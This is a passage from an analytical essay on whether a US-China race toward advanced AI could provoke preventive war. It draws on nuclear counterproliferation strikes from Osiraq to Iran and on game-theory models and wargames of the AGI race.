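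Economic growth alone is unlikely to change the odds fast enough. In Scott Alexander's earlier example, AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, so the American economy gains 25% a year on the Chinese one. Suppose, very crudely, that the two start out equal and that each country's chance of winning a war matches its share of their combined output. China's chance would fall from 50% to about 44% after one year and 34% after three, which is gradual enough for a peaceful deal. It would fall below 23% in a single year only if the American economy more than tripled relative to China's.

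### Whether people and organisations will slow it down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If AI is worse at open-ended research than benchmarks imply, it may also speed up its own development less than the forecasters think.

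In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. Pruet and colleagues note that factory owners at first used electricity only to replace their existing central source of mechanical power. Many of the security experts they interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor for the armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut.

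Slow adoption helps keep the peace by spreading the shift over more years. But a delay that both countries share doesn't reduce the lead. If each army took five years to make full use of a new model, an American lead of seven months in models would become a seven-month lead in weapons five years later. The size of the shift depends on whether one country adopts AI faster than the other.

China may have an advantage here. It accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and Rogelberg (2026) reports that it continues to lead in deploying them. If Chinese factories and armed forces could put a new model to use seven months sooner than American ones, that would cancel out the average American lead. A country with many robots and a slightly worse model might also build weapons faster than one with the best model and few robots.

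Those who expect a much faster change think that AI itself will remove the obstacles. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI would outperform experts, including the engineers, managers and planners whose work now takes so long. If AI could do all that work, a government might need to wait only for construction, physical tests and its own decisions.

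Pruet and colleagues give a military example. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would advance by a century of ordinary progress by 2040. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. At this pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress.

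This is possible, but only if AI speeds up experiments and manufacturing as well as ideas. A new sensor has to work in real seawater, and a navy has to build many of them and train people to use them. But Kapoor and colleagues are writing about society as a whole. A frightened government could waive its usual rules for a few weapons programmes and put its best people on them, even if hospitals and law firms took decades to change. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to doubt explosive economic growth than to doubt that one new weapon could arrive quickly. The weapon's effect on the outcome of a war would still depend on whether the other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

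### What Beijing expects

Chinese leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not the forecasters are right. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Stokes describes China's approach as mixed, messy and still developing. A government in this position may see AI mainly as a source of growth and not expect its rival to become dominant at any particular moment.

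This makes an early Chinese attack less likely, but it could also leave Beijing badly surprised. Delaney suggests that Chinese developers who doubt today's language models might concentrate on other methods that need fewer chips, and discover too late that the American approach had worked. The Chinese government would then have far less time to negotiate than if it had worried sooner.

The Chinese press carries both reassuring and alarming accounts. A reassuring one, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026), put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, and described a growing group of companies matching DeepSeek's advances. If the Chinese government believed this account, it would expect to catch up and would have little reason to risk a war.

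A month later, two days after the AI Futures Project published its forecast, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the following year. The article explained METR's findings in some detail, including the warning that the 80% figure was a guess. Chinese officials can therefore easily follow the American debate, but neither article shows what they think of it.

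Even a leader who accepted the forecasts would need to believe two more things before expecting defeat. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts by 2028. They must also judge whether the United States would be the only country with such AI for long enough to matter, and whether it could use the AI to make victory almost certain within about a year. If they give each of these a 50% chance too, the overall chance is 12.5%. In the running example, B attacks only if this chance is above about 59%, or above about one in three if A offers nothing better than an equal split. The overall chance would reach 59% if each of the three were about 84% likely.

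American officials are uncertain too. None of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt able to predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

### Signs of a shift fast enough to fight over

The most worrying finding about the models would be that the gap between American and Chinese models, measured in months, kept growing. A two-year American lead on several different tests, counting unreleased models, would mean that theft, published methods and open-weight models were no longer enough for China to catch up. It would also matter if AI research kept speeding up at several companies long after they had all adopted reasoning models, because a one-off improvement couldn't explain that. If AI could carry out open-ended research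 by itself, one of the main objections from Kapoor and colleagues would no longer hold.

Evidence about weapons would matter more than any of this. If a country could use AI to design new sensors or interceptors and deploy them in large numbers within a year or two, the balance of power could shift before its rival had time to respond. Proof that it could track most of its rival's missile submarines would be especially serious. Faster economic growth would matter much less unless it was extreme.

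By the time a declining state saw its rival's new weapons in service, most of the fall in its chance of winning might already have happened, and an attack would be worth far less than before. To attack earlier, its leaders would have to decide based only on better AI models and new factories, which are much weaker evidence that they are about to lose.

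## What states have done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent for this decision. Since the 1940s, several governments have watched a rival work towards a bomb and had to choose between attacking the programme and accepting the result, with incomplete evidence. If the theory is right, attacks should have happened mainly when leaders expected a large and rapid loss of power, thought an attack would prevent it, and had little to fear from retaliation.

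### Statistical studies

The theory depends on what leaders expect, which is harder to measure than armies or wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) used a statistical model's forecasts of states' future power as a stand-in for those expectations. It found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

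This supports the theory, though such forecasts probably work best for gradual changes. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the size of the American army in 1938.

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, had found less support for the idea that the preventive motive leads to war. He devised a measure of the motive, checked how often it was present when states went to war, and estimated whether it made war more likely. The motive was common, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

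The two results may be compatible. In Powell's model, only a large and fast decline makes war unavoidable, so a measure that picks up many small declines would show the motive almost everywhere and little effect on war. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) gives some support to this reading. It extended Lemke's work on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, and found that war was more likely when governments paid higher interest on their debts. Rising states may sometimes borrow to buy off a rival, which is harder when credit is expensive. But lenders may also charge more because they already expect a war.

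Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, found that preventive conflict is more likely when one side is much stronger to begin with. This fits the model, in which a smaller loss of power is enough to cause war if the declining state starts out far ahead.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) is the study closest to the AI case. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other state, if the other state's government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, almost three times its standard error. Other researchers have since rerun the original code on the original data and got the same figure,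 which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the study's design.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems to contradict the view that leaders would hold back, but the data include attacks that leaders only considered, and a government can seriously consider an attack and then reject it because of the likely consequences. The targets were also states without nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

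### The programmes that never began

All these studies share a selection problem. A state that expects a rival to attack its weapons programme may never start one, and researchers will then have neither a power shift nor a war to count.

The share of weapons programmes that rivals attack can understate the effect of the threat of attack, because it leaves out the programmes that the threat prevented. Suppose 100 governments want to build a decisive weapon, and 50 of them have a rival willing to attack to stop it. Of those 50, 45 see the danger and give up the idea. The other five build in secret, and three of them are discovered and bombed. The 50 governments without such a rival build undisturbed. A historian would then find three attacks on 55 programmes, a rate of about 5%, and might conclude that rivals rarely fight over such shifts in power, even though the threat of attack prevented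 45 programmes.

The low number of past attacks is therefore weak evidence that a declining state would tolerate a rival's breakthrough. Individual cases are more informative where there is evidence of what leaders believed when they decided.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Although it was much stronger than the Soviet Union, it was the declining state in the theory's terms because its advantage was certain to shrink. Its leaders knew this and were wrong mainly about the timing. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

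American officials were not confident that they could defeat the Soviet Union quickly. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe. So although the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, it could still overrun America's allies.

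A temporary monopoly is much less of a reason to fight if victory isn't assured. Suppose a state expects a 60% chance of winning today and even odds next year, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. Fighting is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the state, while it can get up to 1 + 0.9 × (5 + 2) = 7.3 from peace, so it has no reason to attack even though its position is about to get worse.

American leaders also gave moral reasons for rejecting preventive war. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States." NSC-68, a major strategy paper of 1950, described the idea as repugnant to many Americans. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* interprets these statements as a strong rejection of preventive war on principle. But they date from 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and it is easier to reject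 a war on principle when it also looks impossible to win without unacceptable losses. The case can't show what the same leaders would have done if they had expected a quick and almost bloodless victory, which some writers think superintelligence would make possible.

### China's first bomb

In the early 1960s President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would build a nuclear bomb. The options discussed in Washington included attacking Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union might cooperate against the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

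Officials in the Johnson administration thought the danger was smaller. A State Department planning paper of April 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks, and that even a successful strike was likely to delay the programme by only a few years. Fuhrmann likewise says that the expected military burden was part of why Washington held back. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

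The main changes between 1963 and 1964 were in who was president and how much American officials thought the Chinese bomb would matter, and the programme itself was no less advanced. Power then shifted slowly, because China had no missile that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s. By then the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union, which American planners could hardly have counted on in 1964.

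The United States came closer to attacking North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said of the North's nuclear programme that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it." A war would have been very destructive, and the two sides instead made a deal, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its main nuclear sites in return for energy aid. The United States avoided a war but never found a way to make the North's promise last. The deal collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

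India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved one plan but called it off at the last minute, and that Indian officials held back partly because they feared international condemnation. A count of actual attacks leaves out close calls like these.

### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and destroyed Israel. In his view, the shift in power would have been about as large as one could be. The attack had a good chance of success because Iraq's programme depended heavily on one building. Iraq was also at war with Iran and poorly placed to retaliate.

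The theory explains this decision well, but whether the attack made Israel safer is much less clear, because removing a rival's current means of building a weapon can strengthen its reasons to look for others. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors were monitoring it, so using it to make a bomb would have been difficult. The Belfer Center argues that the attack led to "a far more focused and determined" Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq was close to being able to build them when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted that effort.

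In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning or a public justification. Israel then bombed the reactor on its own, before it began operating. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, and few governments condemned it.

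Bush and Olmert were both sure they could destroy the Syrian reactor, but Israel had more to lose if it survived. A Syrian nuclear weapon would have been a problem for the United States, but possibly a threat to Israel's existence.

Al Kibar was an unusually favourable target. There were 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Those in peacetime modestly delayed the attacked country's programme. Wartime attacks were less successful, because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the rival was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify.

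### The invasion of Iraq

According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the 2003 invasion of Iraq was also a preventive war because its purpose was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. American investigators later found that Iraq did not have an active nuclear weapons programme.

American leaders knew they might be wrong about the timing. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, argued that there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Iraq could get a bomb, but that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." American leaders were confident that the United States could defeat Iraq's army, as it had in 1991, and thought Iraq could do little to retaliate.

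Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden arms programmes explains why that confidence was dangerous. In *When do power shifts lead to war*, they write that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. In the earlier example, B attacked once it thought there was about a one-in-three chance that A was secretly building a decisive weapon. If war did B half as much harm, a chance of about one in six would be enough, and attacks at that level of suspicion would hit a country that wasn't arming about five times out of six.

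Saddam had trouble proving that he had no programme, partly because he had concealed one before. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi nuclear sites survived the 1991 war because the United States didn't know about them. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no programme, American officials could still believe that Iraq was hiding one.

Kocher presents Iraq as a commitment problem, while Debs and Monteiro say imperfect information was the more important cause. Each explanation depends on the other. With perfect information, the United States would have known that there was no programme to stop in 2003. If Saddam could have made a binding promise never to build a bomb, what he was hiding would have mattered much less. Better inspections could have removed the reason for war that year, but not the fear of what he would do once sanctions ended.

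The preventive motive was probably not enough by itself either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans more willing to use force, and some officials also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. The political scientist Jack Levy treats preventive wars as mainly about power, with specific disputes secondary, but Iraq doesn't fit that description neatly. American leaders also badly underestimated the war's toll. Almost 4,500 American service members and far more Iraqis died before the United States withdrew in 2011.

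### The attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in about a week later. At the time, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it decided to. Iran has always denied wanting one, and the same agencies believe it stopped working on a warhead in 2003. Israel and the United States were therefore attacking a capability that Iran might never have used to build a bomb.

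President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. An American official told NPR (2025) that an early intelligence assessment had found only limited damage to critical infrastructure at Fordo, a plant deep inside a mountain. Later assessments were more favourable, and by May 2026 American agencies thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, about six months longer than before the strikes, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

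The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a nuclear bomb. Two months later, the intelligence estimate had not changed. The American attacks focused on Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that Iran probably kept its nuclear material in underground sites too deep for American bombs to reach.

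The six-month estimate may understate what the attacks achieved, because it measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb. The delay therefore lasts as long as Iran doesn't rebuild. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. That is a pause of at least 16 months at the sites the agency can observe. Israel has also killed leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks this has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

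But Iran still has the most important ingredient, highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks it had made about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265–287 kg may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kg at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the material at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

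The attacks also made it much harder to see what Iran is doing. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran hasn't let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

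In the hidden-programme example, B is most likely to attack an innocent country in this situation. The strikes may have reduced the chance that Iran will soon have a bomb, but they also left its enemies less able to tell whether it will, and so more likely to act on suspicion.

The second war had much worse consequences than the first. Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. Fuhrmann had named this as a likely form of retaliation years earlier. A truce in April did not last. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), American intelligence analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war. By late August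 the war was running down American weapons stocks and losing political support at home (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026).

Trump has argued that higher fuel prices are worth paying to keep Iran from getting a bomb. This is consistent if he believes a nuclear-armed Iran would be disastrous, and it supports Fuhrmann and Kreps' finding that governments will make substantial sacrifices if they feel sufficiently threatened. But the attackers have not solved their problem, since they have had to fight twice within nine months and may have to threaten force for as long as Iran keeps its uranium.

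### Germany in 1914

In all these attacks, a stronger state struck a weaker one. Germany in 1914 is the main possible example of a preventive war between great powers, though historians still argue about whether it was one. Russia expected to complete a major expansion of its army around 1917. In the spring of 1914, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, reportedly urged the foreign secretary to bring about a war soon, because Russia would be too strong in two or three years.

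In the 1960s the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted to expand and used the July 1914 crisis to do it. Others think those leaders were taking a defensive gamble, or divide the blame among several governments. If Fischer was right, fear of Russia explains why Germany fought in 1914 rather than later, but not why it wanted a war.

German leaders hoped to defeat France quickly and keep Britain out of the war. According to an essay published by the History News Network, the attack instead convinced a hesitant Britain that Germany was aggressive and had to be stopped. A state that attacks to prevent a future danger can frighten countries that were not its enemies before, and the two-state models in the earlier sections leave out this risk.

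### How an AI project differs from a nuclear programme

The most important difference is that the United States and China can already destroy each other's cities. Leaders have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China in 1969, five years after China's first test, and some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither attack took place. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's main nuclear site in 1991, but Iraq was already under heavy bombing, and the missiles missed by a long way.

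Nuclear weapons may therefore be why such attacks have been so rare, as Fearon would expect. But none of these governments thought its rival would soon be able to disarm it completely. A Chinese leader who expected AI to give the United States that ability would be in a situation with no real precedent.

Fuhrmann points out that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and China is authoritarian. By these measures, an American attack on a Chinese AI project is easier to imagine than the reverse, especially if the United States is trying to protect a lead. However, the pattern comes from a small number of cases, and the United States or Israel carried out many of the attacks.

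Civilian status has not protected nuclear facilities from attack. Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian nuclear power station at Bushehr that West German engineers were helping to build. A 1977 treaty rule specifically protects nuclear power stations, while data centres have only the general protection that the laws of war give civilian property. But bombing a large data centre could interrupt services for banks, hospitals and foreign customers, as Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres did in 2026.

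Advanced AI is also harder to give up than nuclear weapons because of its commercial value. North Korea could freeze its reactor in 1994 without damaging its economy, and most countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes lost little by doing so. A country that stopped developing advanced AI might lose much of its future growth. The threat of attack may therefore deter fewer AI projects than it did nuclear ones, and rivals would have to attack more often or drop the threat.

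Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked. A large AI project relies on many sites, so Iran is a closer comparison. Its enriched uranium resembles an AI model's weights in that both are small, portable and able to survive the destruction of the facility that produced them. The weights are even harder to eliminate because a developer can copy them. However, Iran could turn its uranium into bomb material with a fairly small enrichment plant, whereas a developer who saved only the weights would still need a great many chips.

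Nuclear programmes also give attackers something close to a deadline. Israel wanted to destroy both reactors before they began operating, partly because bombing a working reactor could spread radiation. A nuclear test shows just as clearly that it is too late to stop a rival from getting the bomb. AI developers release one model after another, and no release obviously marks the last chance to act. A government could keep waiting for better evidence until an attack would no longer help, or it could set its own deadline, such as the start of a rival's next large training run, without the rival knowing about it.

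## What models and exercises built for the AI race show

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project, and the nuclear cases are only partly similar. Researchers have therefore modeled the AI race as games, some of them payoff tables and others exercises in which people play the governments. Most of the payoff tables are about whether states will race, and few include attack as an option. They are relevant to preventive war mainly for their assumptions about what states would lose by racing.

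### A race that both sides would rather avoid

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs used to justify a US race to superintelligence make racing a mistake. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue first that a state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has reason to attack while it can, perhaps in a limited way that it hopes won't lead to nuclear war. Second, AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one state that advantage, and such rapid improvement would make it harder to control. Third, even if the winner kept control, the few people who ran the system might have enough power to end democracy at home.

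In the game, the United States and China each choose once whether to hold back or race. In each pair of numbers below, the American payoff comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer that neither races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag.

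Changing one number turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that races alone gets 12 instead of 2.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China now each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1. More trust wouldn't help, because the United States would still race even if it were certain that China would hold back.

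In the trust dilemma, confidence that the other side will hold back is enough reason to hold back too. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the United States should do so if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will. They conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could prevent a race.

That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers in the table. If racing alone were worth 9, the United States would need to think China at least 50% likely to hold back. The table also makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race, although the paper counts being at a rival's mercy among the worst things that can happen to a state. If instead being left behind were worth −90, and a race −45 because each side might lose it, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the United States would need to be about 85% sure that China would hold back.

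Katzke and Futerman show how mistrust can make a dangerous project look sensible. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance of disaster from a Chinese project if it doesn't. A government that cares only about survival will build it, but would hold back if persuaded that the risk of disaster from a Chinese project was below 10%.

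Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also compare the AI contest to a stag hunt. They say the benefits of cooperating include avoiding mistakes, such as escalating because one side overestimates the other's threat. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a third possibility, deadlock, in which both governments prefer a race to a joint pause. This can happen if both think catastrophe very unlikely and expect to gain more by winning than they would lose by coming second. Suppose winning is worth 12, losing is worth −8, and a pause is worth nothing. If each side is equally likely to win, racing is worth 2 to each on average. Better inspections would not stop this race, because neither government wants to stop.

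### How the threat of attack changes the game

Katzke and Futerman don't include attacking as a move in their game, but they argue in the text that racing invites an attack. This is partly why they set the payoff for racing alone so low.

The argument holds only if a state thinks its rival is likely enough to attack. Suppose, leaving out the other dangers, that a state that races alone gets 12 if its rival lets it finish and 2 if the rival attacks. Joint restraint, worth 10, is then better than racing only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. A state that thought an attack less likely than this would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

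A state has less to fear from racing if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, or if leaders would hold back from attacking. Low odds of preventive war can therefore encourage a race that might later produce a dangerous shift in power. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the risk of losing control of the AI or of one's own government would still be reason enough not to race, but leaders who doubt those dangers will find the reply weak.

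They consider three ways the United States might race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race against them. It might hide its project, but they think the data centres, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough to make an attack unnecessary. That would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

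Spying creates a similar problem. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal its research, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

The game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) can take either form. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives W, while the other receives a smaller amount, R, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because the risk of catastrophe is greater.

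Accelerating while the other country stays at the baseline pays if

(0.5 − x)(W − R) > c

The left side is what a country gains by improving its chance of winning. If W is 10, R is 2 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 6 | 6 |
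| It accelerates alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| It stays at the baseline alone | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

If the cost is 1, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the cost to 4 makes the country prefer to match its rival, as in the trust dilemma.

The model therefore allows Katzke and Futerman's answer, but only if both governments believe the danger is large enough. Even then, each must trust that the rival is likely enough to hold back. The required chance is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss, which is 2.4/4, or 60%, in the example. A one-in-nine chance would be enough only if the loss were nine times the gain.

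In a second version, the countries choose in a series of rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If careful development earns more than accelerating alone, cooperation can last for a while even when the one-round game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose careful development earns 0.2 more per round and the shared cost is 1. A country that must pick one pace and keep to it will then stay at the baseline only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 12.5%. As AGI gets closer, winning matters more relative to the ordinary returns.

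The countries can also agree that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This punishment works only if each can see what the other is doing and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Although the model wasn't built to study war, it has the same commitment problem, because the game ends once one country builds AGI and the other can no longer punish it.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, neither country can attack. They list great-power conflict among the dangers in c, but the countries incur c only when AGI arrives, and a preventive attack would come before that. The runner-up still benefits from AGI, so it has much less to fear than a state facing total defeat. They suggest that future models could give the two countries different payoffs, different beliefs or private information, all of which matter for preventive war.

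### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models two states that are close to AGI and can each deploy it or wait. Waiting leaves more time for safety research, but the first state to deploy takes almost the whole prize, while a failure harms both equally.

Suppose two states are racing to build AGI. Safe AGI is worth 40 to the winner, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 200. The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18. The state that comes second can expect −0.2 × 200 = −40, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Each state would therefore rather go first, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

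If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 400, deploying first is worth −58 and coming second is worth −80. The difference is still 22, so neither state has any more reason to wait. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If the rival might also wait, and both would then gain and lose nothing, waiting is better in the first case when the chance that the rival waits is above 55%. When the catastrophe means a loss of 400, a chance of about 28% is enough. So when both states might wait, a worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman would expect.

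Tan attributes the difference between his findings and those of Abraham and colleagues to timing. Their countries choose before the race begins, whereas his states are already racing and expect each other to continue. If both are right, a shared fear of catastrophe could help prevent a race but would do little to stop one that was nearly over.

Fear of an AI catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a state thinks its system has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, letting the rival go first adds 20 to the state's expected loss, so it has more reason to hurry.

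One remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the runner-up were sure to get about 44% of it, neither state would deploy until the expected benefits to both outweighed the costs. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming dominant, and according to preventive-war theory, a rival can't rely on that kind of promise.

Tan expects inspections to calm the race early on, when they show that neither side is ready. Near the end, inspections might show a lagging state that it is about to lose, and that state might rush out an unsafe system. The model doesn't include attacks, but a state warned this way could also bomb its rival's data centres.

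### A model that includes attacks

In Philip Root's model for RAND, described earlier, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds pre-emptive strikes, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and repeated rounds of play. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable.

Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can help players cooperate, but only under fairly demanding conditions. This is surprising because repetition usually gives players a reason to cooperate today so that others will cooperate tomorrow. But a state that fears a sudden breakthrough may not expect many more rounds in which to reward or punish its rival.

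Root finds that cooperation to limit the technology can be worthwhile, but only once the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. In both RAND models and in Katzke and Futerman, restraint therefore depends on fear of the technology itself. None of them shows that two governments afraid only of each other would stop racing.

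### What players did in exercises

The models assume that governments will act on their beliefs about AGI. RAND used its Day After AGI exercises to examine how people reason when given such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Players advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They learned from intelligence reports that China had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

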